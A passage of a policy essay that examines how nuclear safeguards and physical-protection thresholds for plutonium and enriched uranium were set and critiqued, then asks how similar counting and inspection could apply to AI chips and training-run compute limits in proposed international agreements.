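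Plutonium's toxicity is another reason to guard small amounts, since a thief could contaminate a building with far less than an SQ. Under the 1989 recommendations, a state that believes someone might try to disperse plutonium should choose whichever category it thinks necessary, regardless of the quantities in the table.

These documents explain why guards should worry about smaller amounts than inspectors do, but not why the threshold is 2 kg rather than 1 kg or 3 kg. In 1989 the IAEA listed the factors behind the categories, including the material's type, isotopes, chemical form, dilution, radiation and quantity, but it gave no calculation that leads from them to 2 kg. The other explanations for the figure are therefore inferences.

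The most plausible explanation is that the Category I threshold leaves a margin for repeated thefts. A Category II store holds less than 2 kg of plutonium, so thieves who avoided Category I sites would have to rob at least five stores to collect 8 kg, or at least three to collect 4 kg. If Category I began at 8 kg, they might need only two stores for 8 kg and one for 4 kg. For HEU, they would need to rob at least six Category II stores to collect 25 kg of uranium-235.

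The chance that every theft succeeds falls quickly as the number of thefts rises. If each theft independently had a one in three chance of success, the chance of all succeeding would be about 4 percent for three thefts and 0.4 percent for five. In practice, the chances are not independent. The first theft discovered would put other sites on alert, but a gang skilled enough to rob one store might well be able to rob another. An employee could also steal repeatedly from the same store if the operator kept replacing the material.

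A second inference is that a 2 kg limit is easier to apply to a category than to the SQ, because the category threshold applies to the amount in the store, while the SQ applies to the amount that may be missing. A plant manager can easily tell whether a store has more than 2 kg of plutonium. Finding out whether 2 kg has disappeared from a large reprocessing plant is much harder. By the 95 and 5 percent standard used earlier, the standard deviation of the plant's annual balance would have to be about 0.6 kg, which is less than 0.01 percent of the 8,000 kg that the plant handles in a year. So the IAEA could recommend Category I protection from 2 kg without asking anyone to measure better, but it could not have made 2 kg the SQ without setting a goal that large plants could not meet.

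Cost is another likely influence, as it was on the SQ. Member states jointly fund IAEA inspections, but the agency doesn't pay for guards, so a strict recommendation adds nothing to its inspection budget. Each government decides how to divide the cost of guards between taxpayers and operators.

A weakness of this explanation is that the governments that advise the IAEA on physical protection also have nuclear industries that would have to pay for the guards. A low threshold may have cost them little. A plant that handles tonnes of plutonium needs Category I protection whether the category begins at 2 kg or 8 kg. The choice matters only to sites with amounts in between, mostly laboratories and small fuel plants. A lower SQ, however, would mean more work at every large plant under safeguards.

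Kikuchi would separate the two systems further. He thinks national authorities that use material accounts to catch thieves should set their own goals for the smallest theft an operator must detect and how quickly the operator must detect it. These goals would depend on the attackers a country expects and the harm those attackers could do with the material, so, unlike the SQ, they could differ between countries.

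The 2 kg threshold has drawn much less criticism than the SQ, although some of the same arguments apply to it. If Cochran and Paine are right that 1 kg of plutonium can be enough for a weapon, a Category II store could contain almost enough for two. It would have a barrier and constant surveillance, but the recommendations do not call for an inner area. A thief would still need the skill to make a weapon from so little plutonium, unless they planned to sell it to a government that had that skill.

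## What does a threshold based on mass leave out?

Two stores can hold the same mass of plutonium and pose very different risks. If one holds it as metal and the other as a trace in tanks of dilute acid, thieves would have far less processing to do with the metal. SQs and protection categories account for some differences, since both separate HEU from LEU and the categories also allow weaker protection for highly radioactive material. Otherwise, both depend mostly on mass. Regulators have tried to adjust for enrichment, chemical form, dilution and radiation, with mixed results.

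### Weighting uranium by its enrichment

The IAEA has a unit, the effective kilogram, that gives less weight to uranium-235 when it is mixed with a lot of uranium-238. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the formula is

effective kilograms = kilograms of uranium × enrichment²

where enrichment is a fraction, so 20 percent is 0.2. Multiplying by the enrichment once gives the mass of uranium-235. Multiplying a second time discounts that mass for dilution, because a weapon made from less enriched uranium would need much more material and be harder to build.

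Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012), in *Significant Quantities Rant*, recommended the significant quantity to people estimating how many bombs a stock of uranium could make. They credit Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, with pointing out that the IAEA already had such a measure. Their main example was Iran's stock of 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent. The Economist had paraphrased an Israeli intelligence chief as saying this would be enough for up to four weapons if enriched to 90 percent.

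| Way of counting 100 kg of uranium at 20 percent | Result |
|---|---|
| Total uranium divided by 25 kg (a mistake) | 4 |
| Uranium-235 divided by the SQ for HEU | 0.8 SQ |
| Uranium-235 divided by the SQ for LEU, if enrichment were just under 20 percent | 0.27 SQ |
| Effective kilograms | 4 |

The first row gives the official's number, but it is wrong as a count of SQs because the 25 kg refers only to uranium-235. Further enrichment would not change this. It concentrates the uranium-235 without adding any, so Iran would still have had at most 20 kg. The official may have assumed, as Cochran and Paine do, that a weapon needs less than one SQ. The 4 in the last row matches the four bombs only by coincidence.

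The White House made a similar claim that year, saying that the more than 400 kg of HEU the United States had removed from other countries was enough for 16 bombs. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues pointed out that some of this was Soviet-made fuel enriched to only about 36 percent. If the average enrichment was 36 percent, the 400 kg contained 144 kg of uranium-235, or just under 6 SQs, and amounted to 52 effective kilograms.

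They then compared the 52 with the SQ of 25 kg and concluded that the material was just enough for two SQs. That comparison is doubtful because the two units don't match even for weapon-grade uranium.

| Enrichment | Uranium in one SQ | Effective kilograms in one SQ |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 28 kg | 22.5 |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 15 |
| 20 percent | 125 kg | 5 |
| Just under 20 percent | 375 kg | 15 |
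| 5 percent | 1,500 kg | 3.75 |

The table shows how uneven the SQ is. Uranium at 20 percent enrichment reaches one SQ with less than a quarter of the effective kilograms that weapon-grade uranium needs. Just below 20 percent, the amount needed for one SQ triples, though the material is almost the same and the effective kilogram has no such jump there.

The relative size of Iran's enriched uranium stocks in June 2025 depends heavily on the unit used. The uranium enriched up to 5 percent may have contained slightly more uranium-235 than the uranium enriched up to 60 percent. But the 60 percent stock was between two and three times as large when counted in SQs, and more than ten times as large in effective kilograms (159 against 15).

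The effective kilogram measures uranium at its current enrichment, which can mislead inspectors if the state has enrichment plants. The Australian paper *The Categorisation of Nuclear Material in the Context of Integrated Safeguards* compares the work needed to enrich the same batch of natural uranium to different levels. Reaching 19.9 percent takes about 90 percent of the work needed to reach 93 percent, but the batch then has only about a fifth of the effective kilograms it would have at 93 percent. The unit is therefore a better guide to what a gang without centrifuges could do than to what a government with them could do, even though the IAEA created it for safeguards.

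The 20 percent line also determines how operators must guard high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the fuel for many new reactor designs. HALEU is enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 percent, so it never rises above Category II. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged this treatment in November 2025 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel*. He cited NRC comments, almost 50 years old, on a State Department cable about such uranium, and called for an international review of small reactors that would use it. His conference paper *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) proposes protection similar to Category I from about 20 kg of contained uranium-235. At just under 20 percent enrichment, that is about 4 of the IAEA's effective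 kilograms, close to the 4.5 at which uranium enriched to 90 percent enters Category I, so his figure is at least consistent with the IAEA's unit. The American Nuclear Society, replying to an earlier article that Lyman co-wrote, said that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. That record is reassuring about research reactors, but Lyman is worried about power reactor projects that would need between hundreds of kilograms and tens of tonnes.

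### The Department of Energy's attractiveness levels

The effective kilogram does not distinguish between uranium metal and uranium in a chemical compound. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons as well as scrap and waste, classifies material by form before considering quantity. It assigns each item an attractiveness level from A to E, based on how useful the item would be to someone making a weapon. The level and quantity together determine a category from I to IV, with Category I again the strictest.

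The first three rows of the table show the Category I thresholds as of 1995, from Cochran and Paine. The limits for Levels D and E come from the department's 2019 standard on nuclear material accounting, as described in *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security* (Horowitz, 2025). Steven Horowitz of Sandia National Laboratories wrote the report for the department.

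| Level | Material | Where Category I begins |
|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons and test devices | Any assembled weapon or test device |
| B | Pure metal and other material usable without chemical processing | 2 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 5 kg of uranium-235 |
| C | High-grade material that is easy to convert to metal, such as oxides | 6 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 20 kg of uranium-235 |
| D | Low-grade material that is more dilute or less pure | Never; Category II at most |
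| E | All other accountable material | Never; counts only as a reportable quantity |

The Level B thresholds match those for Category I in the international table. The department triples them for plutonium and quadruples them for uranium-235 if a thief would first have to convert the material to metal. The Level C thresholds had not changed by 2019, at least for the concentrated solutions that Horowitz discusses.

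Suppose a site has 3 kg of unirradiated plutonium, which the international table puts in Category I whatever its form. If it is metal, the department also puts it in Category I. If it is pure oxide powder, it is Level C, which reaches Category I only at 6 kg. If it is spread through 60 kg of solid material, it makes up 5 percent of the weight and is Level D, which does not reach Category I in any amount. If it is dissolved in 6,000 liters of liquid, at half a gram per liter, it is Level E.

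To stop a site from lowering the level with heavy packaging, the department's rules base the percentage on the weight of the material without any cladding or container that someone could easily remove mechanically. But a site may use an item's own weight to justify a lower level if thieves would need special equipment to move it and the site keeps that equipment locked up and alarmed.

Attractiveness levels make sense for an agency with such varied material. A rule that treated a finished weapon component and a drum of contaminated scrap alike would either waste guards on the drum or leave the component poorly guarded. But attractiveness levels require the department to know much more about each item than its mass.

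The levels also create new thresholds. A plutonium solution is Level D at 24 grams per liter and Level C at 26. A tank with 10 kg of plutonium could therefore move from Category II to Category I if some of the water evaporated. In a processing plant, where concentrations change from one stage to the next, the operator would have to guard each area as if it held the most attractive material likely to be there.

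### The discount for radiation

The category table allows less protection for irradiated fuel with a dose rate above 1 gray per hour at one meter because such fuel is assumed to be self-protecting, meaning dangerous enough to stop a thief. The NRC concluded in 2015 that this dose rate would probably not be enough, because thieves might complete the theft before the radiation incapacitated them.

Horowitz cites a 2005 Oak Ridge National Laboratory study which found that 100 grays per hour would incapacitate a person in about 30 minutes, after a total dose of 50 grays. At 1 gray per hour, someone standing a meter away would take 50 hours to receive that dose. A much smaller dose can kill, but death may come weeks later, too late to stop a theft.

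The NRC's staff therefore proposed raising the threshold to 50 grays per hour. Material above it would be exempt from protection against theft, instead of dropping one category, although rules against sabotage could still apply. Even at the new threshold, a person a meter away would take about an hour to receive the dose in the Oak Ridge example. The exemption therefore depends on thieves having to work close to the material or needing a long time to remove it.

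Rather than rely on one dose rate, the Department of Energy lets a site reduce radioactive material to Level E if the site analyzes each task thieves would have to complete and how long it would take, and shows that the radiation would incapacitate them before they finished. This tests whether radiation would stop a theft more directly than a fixed dose rate does, but every site has to do the analysis, and the result depends on its assumptions about the thieves' skill.

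Any reduction in protection allowed because of an item's radiation is also temporary. In spent fuel that has been out of a reactor for decades, most of the penetrating radiation comes from cesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years. An item that emits 4 grays per hour at one meter today would emit 1 gray per hour in about 60 years. It would still contain nearly all its plutonium, and the operator would then have to guard it more heavily. A country that plans to store spent fuel for a century should allow for the cost of this extra protection when it designs the store.

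The same problem affects IAEA safeguards, which define irradiated material more loosely. Under the criteria in force when the Australian paper appeared, the material only had to contain "substantial amounts of fission products", with no minimum dose rate. The paper raises the question of whether inspectors should check spent fuel more closely once it has lost much of its radiation, because a state would then need less shielding and simpler equipment to handle it. The question was timely because the IAEA planned to lengthen the timeliness goal for spent fuel from three months to a year in states where it was confident that there was no undeclared activity.

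Radiation makes stolen material harder to turn into a nuclear weapon but more harmful if someone scatters it. According to Horowitz, the NRC acknowledges that its rules do not adequately cover the use of plutonium or enriched uranium in a device designed to spread radioactive material. Ranking material only by how attractive it is for nuclear weapons would leave that gap open.

### The NRC's unfinished rule

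The NRC has spent more than fifteen years considering whether to add attractiveness to its own categories. Two of its staff, Harris and Rivers (2016), noted in *Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* that the agency had last updated its rules for protecting this material more than 30 years earlier. In 2009, staff reviewing the rules for reprocessing plants recommended including attractiveness, partly because full Category I protection might burden such plants unnecessarily. The agency's commissioners approved a revised scheme in 2010 but left reprocessing for a separate, lower-priority rule. The NRC abandoned that rule in 2021 because no company seemed likely to apply for a license soon.

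In January 2015 the staff completed the technical basis for the main rule. They kept the existing table and added a dilution factor,

dilution factor = weight of uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium ÷ total weight of material

where the total excludes anything a thief could separate quickly without special tools. Solid material would count as moderately dilute from 1 percent to just under 10 percent for plutonium and uranium-233, and from 1 percent to just under 20 percent for uranium-235. For solutions the range was from 1 gram to just under 25 grams per liter.

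A Category I quantity of moderately dilute material would get roughly Category II protection. The table, based on Horowitz's comparison, shows what an operator would save.

| Requirement | Ordinary Category I | Moderately dilute Category I |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent anyone from removing the material | Detect a theft at once and delay the thieves so that local police can promptly recover the material |
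| Armed staff | At least ten tactical responders, plus armed officers | Armed guards, with no minimum number |
| Insiders | Insider risk analysis, behavioral monitoring and a two-person rule | Background checks through an access authorization program |
| Alarm stations | Two on site, both bullet-resisting | One bullet-resisting station on site; the second may be elsewhere |

Another part of the same document gives the minimum as eight responders instead of ten. Either way, the operator could save a lot on staff, because it has to keep the responders on site at all hours.

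The case for relying on the police is that dilute material is bulky and takes time to process. To get 2 kg of plutonium from material that is 1 percent plutonium, thieves would have to take 200 kg, which they would struggle to move quickly. At just under 10 percent, they would need a little over 20 kg, which one person could carry. They would still have to extract the plutonium, which would give the police some time, but the lower level of protection for material this concentrated depends heavily on the police finding it quickly.

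The proposal would also have made operators with Category I material analyze the risk from insiders and fix any weaknesses they found, and the staff wanted stricter requirements for training, testing and weapons. The rule would therefore have raised costs for some licensees and lowered them for others.

The 2015 scheme never became a final rule. The NRC's *Supplement to Fuel Cycle Program Integrated Schedule* (2025) records that the Commission suspended the work in April 2016. The Commission restarted it in August 2018 solely to turn the security orders issued after the attacks of September 11, 2001 into general regulations. The staff then advised dropping this narrower rule too. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Mulls Terminating Special Nuclear Material Security Rulemaking* (2019) quotes an October 2019 memo in which the agency's executive director wrote that the rule was "not cost justified". She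 was judging the narrowed version, which would mostly have repeated orders already in force, so her conclusion does not show that the 2015 scheme would have failed the same test.

The Commission rejected the advice in August 2021 and asked for a paper with a full range of options. The staff held public meetings in 2022 and 2023 on topics including each of the three categories, spent fuel and the radiation threshold. In May 2025 they still expected to deliver the paper that year. The NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2025 Commission Papers*, which lists the Commission's decisions on papers from that year, contained no decision on material categories as of its late August 2026 update.

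Other security rules did change. Fuel plants had to comply with new rules on firearms background checks and reporting security incidents after their temporary exemptions expired in March 2025. In February 2026 the NRC (2026) dropped three rulemakings after President Trump ordered a reform of the agency. Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reported that they concerned security at an underground waste repository and for spent fuel. In June the Commission decided on a staff proposal to change how the agency rates the seriousness of security failings that its inspectors find. None of these actions added dilution or attractiveness to the category table.

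Horowitz thinks that companies could still use the 2015 work when they apply for licenses. Some developers of advanced reactors may want to reprocess fuel on site, and the NRC has no settled rules for protecting such plants. Its strictest accounting rules exclude reprocessing plants, though the 2009 review proposed ending that exclusion. Horowitz suggests that a company whose plant keeps its product under 10 percent plutonium might argue for the requirements that apply to moderately dilute material. If the NRC accepted such arguments one license at a time, attractiveness could become part of American practice without a general rule. But each company would have to negotiate its own terms, and other companies and the public would find it harder to predict the result.

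### A finer scale or a simple table?

Neither the IAEA's SQs nor the category table matches hazard very closely. Goddard and colleagues found that the SQs leave some materials too loosely controlled and others too tightly, and the same is probably true of the category table. A more detailed scale could correct both errors, but regulators would have to measure more, check more and persuade more people to agree.

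Some corrections are much easier to make than others. Bunn's suggestion, the effective kilogram, can be calculated from only the weight and enrichment of the uranium, which operators already record. Correcting for dilution also requires a judgment about what thieves could separate easily. Correcting for radiation requires a measurement that someone has to repeat as the material ages. Chemical form changes whenever a plant processes the material, so an inspector would need to know what was in each vessel on the day of a visit.

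Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues strongly criticized how people use the SQ but defended it as a common reference point, because governments had agreed on it and anyone could use it without first estimating the skill of a particular country or group. Those are good reasons to keep a simple unit for public discussion and for comparing countries. They are weaker reasons to use it to decide how many guards a particular building needs, because the regulator can find out exactly what is inside.

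The Australian paper considers adding a class between LEU and HEU, and separate classes for plutonium based on its isotopes, but warns that a new scheme could lead to "excessive rigidity". It favors having IAEA staff take such differences into account informally, under guidelines that would make their decisions more transparent. This would avoid years of negotiation over definitions, but it would also give inspectors more discretion, which several governments already distrust.

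Finer classes might not have changed much for plutonium, because most of the plutonium under safeguards when the paper appeared came from ordinary power reactors and so had a similar composition. The IAEA treats nearly all plutonium alike on the grounds that a weapon is theoretically possible with any grade. A class for weapon-grade plutonium would have affected few civil plants, and a lenient class for the rest would have applied to most of the world's civil stock.

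Disputes over HALEU show how hard it would be to agree on rules for fuel form. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels* (2025), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concludes that fresh HALEU in small coated particles needs no more security than ordinary reactor fuel. Lyman would protect HALEU much like weapon-usable material once there is enough of it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, he and his co-authors on the earlier article also suggested keeping the enrichment of power reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent. A regulator that added fuel form to its table would have to choose between these views, and companies with a lot of money at stake would try to influence the choice.

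Simple tables affect commercial decisions too. The American Nuclear Society's *Urenco USA gets OK to enrich uranium up to 10 percent* explains that people often define HALEU as starting at 10 percent enrichment because stricter NRC security rules begin there. Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just under it, but when there are only a few thresholds, the public can at least see where companies are doing this.

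Most of the corrections regulators have tried would reduce protection for some material. Dilution, radiation and difficult chemistry have all been used to justify fewer guards, and Lyman is unusual in proposing more. Wrongly keeping dilute plutonium in Category I wastes the operator's money on guards, but wrongly moving it to a lower category may let thieves get material for a weapon. Regulators should therefore demand stronger evidence for reducing protection than for increasing it. The present radiation threshold, which the NRC's own staff doubted would stop a thief, does not meet that standard.

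## Could AI chips and training runs be counted as nuclear material is?

Inspectors could count AI chips much as they count fuel assemblies. But they would not learn from the count what the chips had computed, and most of the limits in proposed AI agreements apply to computation. Since 2023, several writers have borrowed from nuclear safeguards to design such agreements, comparing chips with uranium or a new inspectorate with the IAEA. The limits that most resemble the SQ come from reasoning other than these comparisons.

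### Chips, computation and training runs

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. In a training run, computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. A run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

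Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips working together in a data center. One common chip, Nvidia's H100, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Writers on AI policy measure the capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents.

A government would want to know what a model will be able to do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit capability, but limit computation instead because it can be measured. Measuring plutonium in kilograms has the same appeal, since inspectors can weigh material without judging its owner's intentions.

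### Proposals that borrow from safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. A seller would need a license naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centers to check the chips' locations against the records, and cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Officials would also verify that owners had scrapped the chips they reported as obsolete.

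Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium in general, not to the SQ. They are also concerned with a different adversary from the IAEA's. They want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and they expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Their plan for chips therefore has more in common with export controls and physical protection than with safeguards.

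Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. An International AI Agency would set standards and check compliance, and members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not meet the standards. The NPT similarly makes nuclear exports conditional on IAEA safeguards. Belfield likens training a model to enriching uranium but does not use the SQ to decide how many chips would count as a large quantity.

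The supply of chips may be easier to control than the supply of nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chip production have only one to three. A register of chips could begin with reports from six companies.

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have written a full draft treaty. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They believe superintelligence could otherwise lead to human extinction. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster with more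 capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

Scher and colleagues liken their system to IAEA safeguards because countries could keep using chips as long as inspectors could check what they were doing. They chose the figure of 16 because so few chips would take a long time to reach the banned level, small training runs probably pose little risk, and few individuals own equipment that cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also thought smaller clusters would be too hard to find. They did not take the figure from the SQ, but they call their numbers best guesses, much as the IAEA conceded that nobody could deduce the SQ from physical axioms.

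The closest match to the SQ is the compute threshold in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), defined as the quantity of computation above which a violation of the agreement becomes possible. Like the IAEA's definition of the SQ, this one depends on what is possible, so it marks the point where inspectors should start to worry, which may be well below the point where harm is likely. *How to Catch a GPU* cites earlier work on AI regulation for its definition, not the IAEA, so the resemblance may be accidental. An important difference is that the compute threshold depends on what governments have agreed to ban, whereas the SQ depends on the physics and engineering of making a bomb.

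Koopmanschap and Barten also collected the thresholds from MIRI's draft and three other proposals published in 2025, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. In the table, "regulated" means the activity would need a license or monitoring. The last column converts computing speeds into numbers of H100s, at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Clusters regulated above |
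|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, while proposals for the plutonium SQ range from 1 kg to 8 kg. People who argue about plutonium have decades of experience with weapons, but nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say they set a low limit because of this uncertainty.

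### How long would a banned training run take?

The IAEA schedules inspections by conversion time, and the nearest counterpart for chips is the time a cluster would need to complete a banned training run:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of capacity in use)

The table assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that the run uses 40 percent of this capacity. Like the IAEA's conversion times, it also assumes that everything else is ready, which here means that the chips are installed and the data and software are prepared.

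| H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The results depend on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years instead of five, because they assume 50 percent use and less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Large clusters may take longer than the table shows because their chips spend more time waiting for data from one another.

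If inspectors wanted to visit at least once before anyone could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, an annual visit would be enough for 16 chips. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about one visit a month, which is the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium. A cluster of 10,000 would need a visit every three days, and a data center with 100,000 could finish a banned run in about seven hours. Periodic visits are therefore practical only for small clusters, which inspectors are least likely to know about.

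Under MIRI's draft, governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days. About 320 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so the register alone would be too slow to catch such a run. The draft adds continuous on-site checks of declared clusters, which could include resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity and network traffic. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP began.

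Continuous inspection has a precedent in arms control. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. After studying 33 treaties, they recommend continuous monitoring of computation, with on-site inspections as a backup. They found that inspectors from international bodies rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors that governments send to check on each other.

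Late detection would also do more damage with training runs than with plutonium, which a government must still convert for use in a weapon after diverting it. Once a training run ends, anyone with access to the model can copy its weights, and confiscating the chips would not remove those copies. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and some had published the weights. Their draft would ban anyone from giving these models more than 10²³ FLOP of further training, but it would not try to recall them.

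### Counting the chips

A chip can carry a serial number, so inspectors could compare an operator's list with the chips in the building, as they do with sealed cans of plutonium. They would not need to check every chip. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for the number to examine each year:

chips to examine = F × ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

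where N is the number of chips on the list, M is the number a violator would need, p is the chance of detection that inspectors want, and F is the number of rounds of inspection in a year. Take a data center with 100,000 chips and a 95 percent chance of detection. If a violator would need 10,000 of them, inspectors have to find only 29 randomly chosen chips in each round. If 1,000 would be enough, they have to find about 300. For 17 chips, the smallest number above MIRI's hardware threshold, they have to find about 17,600. As with the SQ, a lower threshold means more work at the same site.

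Counting AI chips and training runs this way requires a body that can demand a list of them. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one and discusses three in detail. Krawec draws comparisons with these tools rather than with the SQ.

| IAEA tool | Possible version for AI | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
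| Database of news, research and other public information | A public database of model releases, company statements, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports from states | Extra reports from developers on computation, incidents and outside audits | Medium, because it depends on developers' goodwill |
| Itemized list of all nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of all hardware at a data center | Low, because it needs a central authority with the power to require it |

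Of the three tools, the one closest to the count inspectors would need is therefore the least feasible at present. Krawec rates its feasibility low for political reasons, not because chips are hard to list. Belfield's register could start without a new authority, but inspectors would still need permission to enter data centers to check it.

Inspectors would also have to find chips that nobody had declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed about 1.1 million more to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of the rest are traceable too, but that about a million could remain unaccounted for. A gap this large reflects missing records rather than measurement error, unlike the MUF of a nuclear plant, so governments could reduce it by requiring owners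 to report their chips.

Satellites would help only with large sites. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. The coolers for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers therefore seems true only of big ones. Even a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner made an effort to hide it.

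Satellites reliably reveal only clusters more than 600 times the size of MIRI's hardware threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and would rely on sales records, police work and whistleblowers. The IAEA faced a similar problem with Iraq's secret sites.

### Accounting for the computation

A limit on chips also needs a time limit. The amount of plutonium in a sealed can stays roughly the same, but a chip keeps producing computation for as long as it runs. At 40 percent use, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so a single chip would pass MIRI's monitoring threshold in under ten months. In this respect, a chip is more like an enrichment centrifuge, which can process one batch after another, than like uranium.

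A proposal that limits both clusters and training runs implies a time limit, which is how long the largest unregulated cluster would need to reach each training threshold.

| Proposal | Largest unregulated cluster | Time to reach regulated training | Time to reach banned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 H100s | 8 years | About 800 years |
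| Aguirre | About 1,000 H100s | 9.5 months | About 80 years |

Five years is a reasonable margin for MIRI's ban, since owners typically replace AI chips after a few years. The margin for monitored training is much smaller, because someone with 16 H100s could complete a run above 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks without having to declare the equipment.

Owners could also combine small clusters, as a state might combine small stocks of plutonium. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months if they worked as efficiently as a single site. MIRI's draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on a task. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that developers are finding ways to train models over slower connections, which would make scattered clusters more useful.

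At a large declared data center, how the operator uses the chips matters more than how many there are. Inspectors could try to balance the computation as they balance plutonium, by subtracting the declared work from the total the chips performed. A center with 100,000 H100s at 40 percent use performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. By the 95 and 5 percent standard used earlier for plutonium, inspectors could detect a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP only if the balance had a standard deviation of no more than 0.024 percent of the year's total. Inspectors at a large reprocessing plant would need similar precision, a standard deviation of 0.03 percent, to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium.

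More frequent balances would help detect a hidden run only if the operator did it quickly. If done in one day, the whole run would take up almost 30 percent of that day's computation and would be hard to miss, but if spread evenly over the year, it would take up only 0.08 percent of each day's.

The alternative is evidence that does not depend on the balance, such as the IAEA gets from seals and cameras. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could repeat some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needed much faster connections than running one, so a data center with slow connections could serve its customers but would struggle to train a large model. Scher and colleagues concede that methods for checking how people use chips are still at an early stage.

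### What would the inspections cost?

In an early estimate from 2023, Baker compared the inspection of AI chips with IAEA inspections in three ways. He concluded that the direct costs of inspecting chips would be lower or roughly similar, by which he meant less than ten times as high.

| Measure | IAEA inspections | Inspections of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the task | 2,900 field inspections a year | 100 to 1,000 large data centers, fewer of them with advanced AI chips |
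| Items examined each year | 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
| Production lost to inspections | 0.002 percent of world output | 0.006 percent of world output |

Baker called these estimates extremely rough. They also leave out the cost of developing the chips his system depends on, which must be able to securely record their own use.

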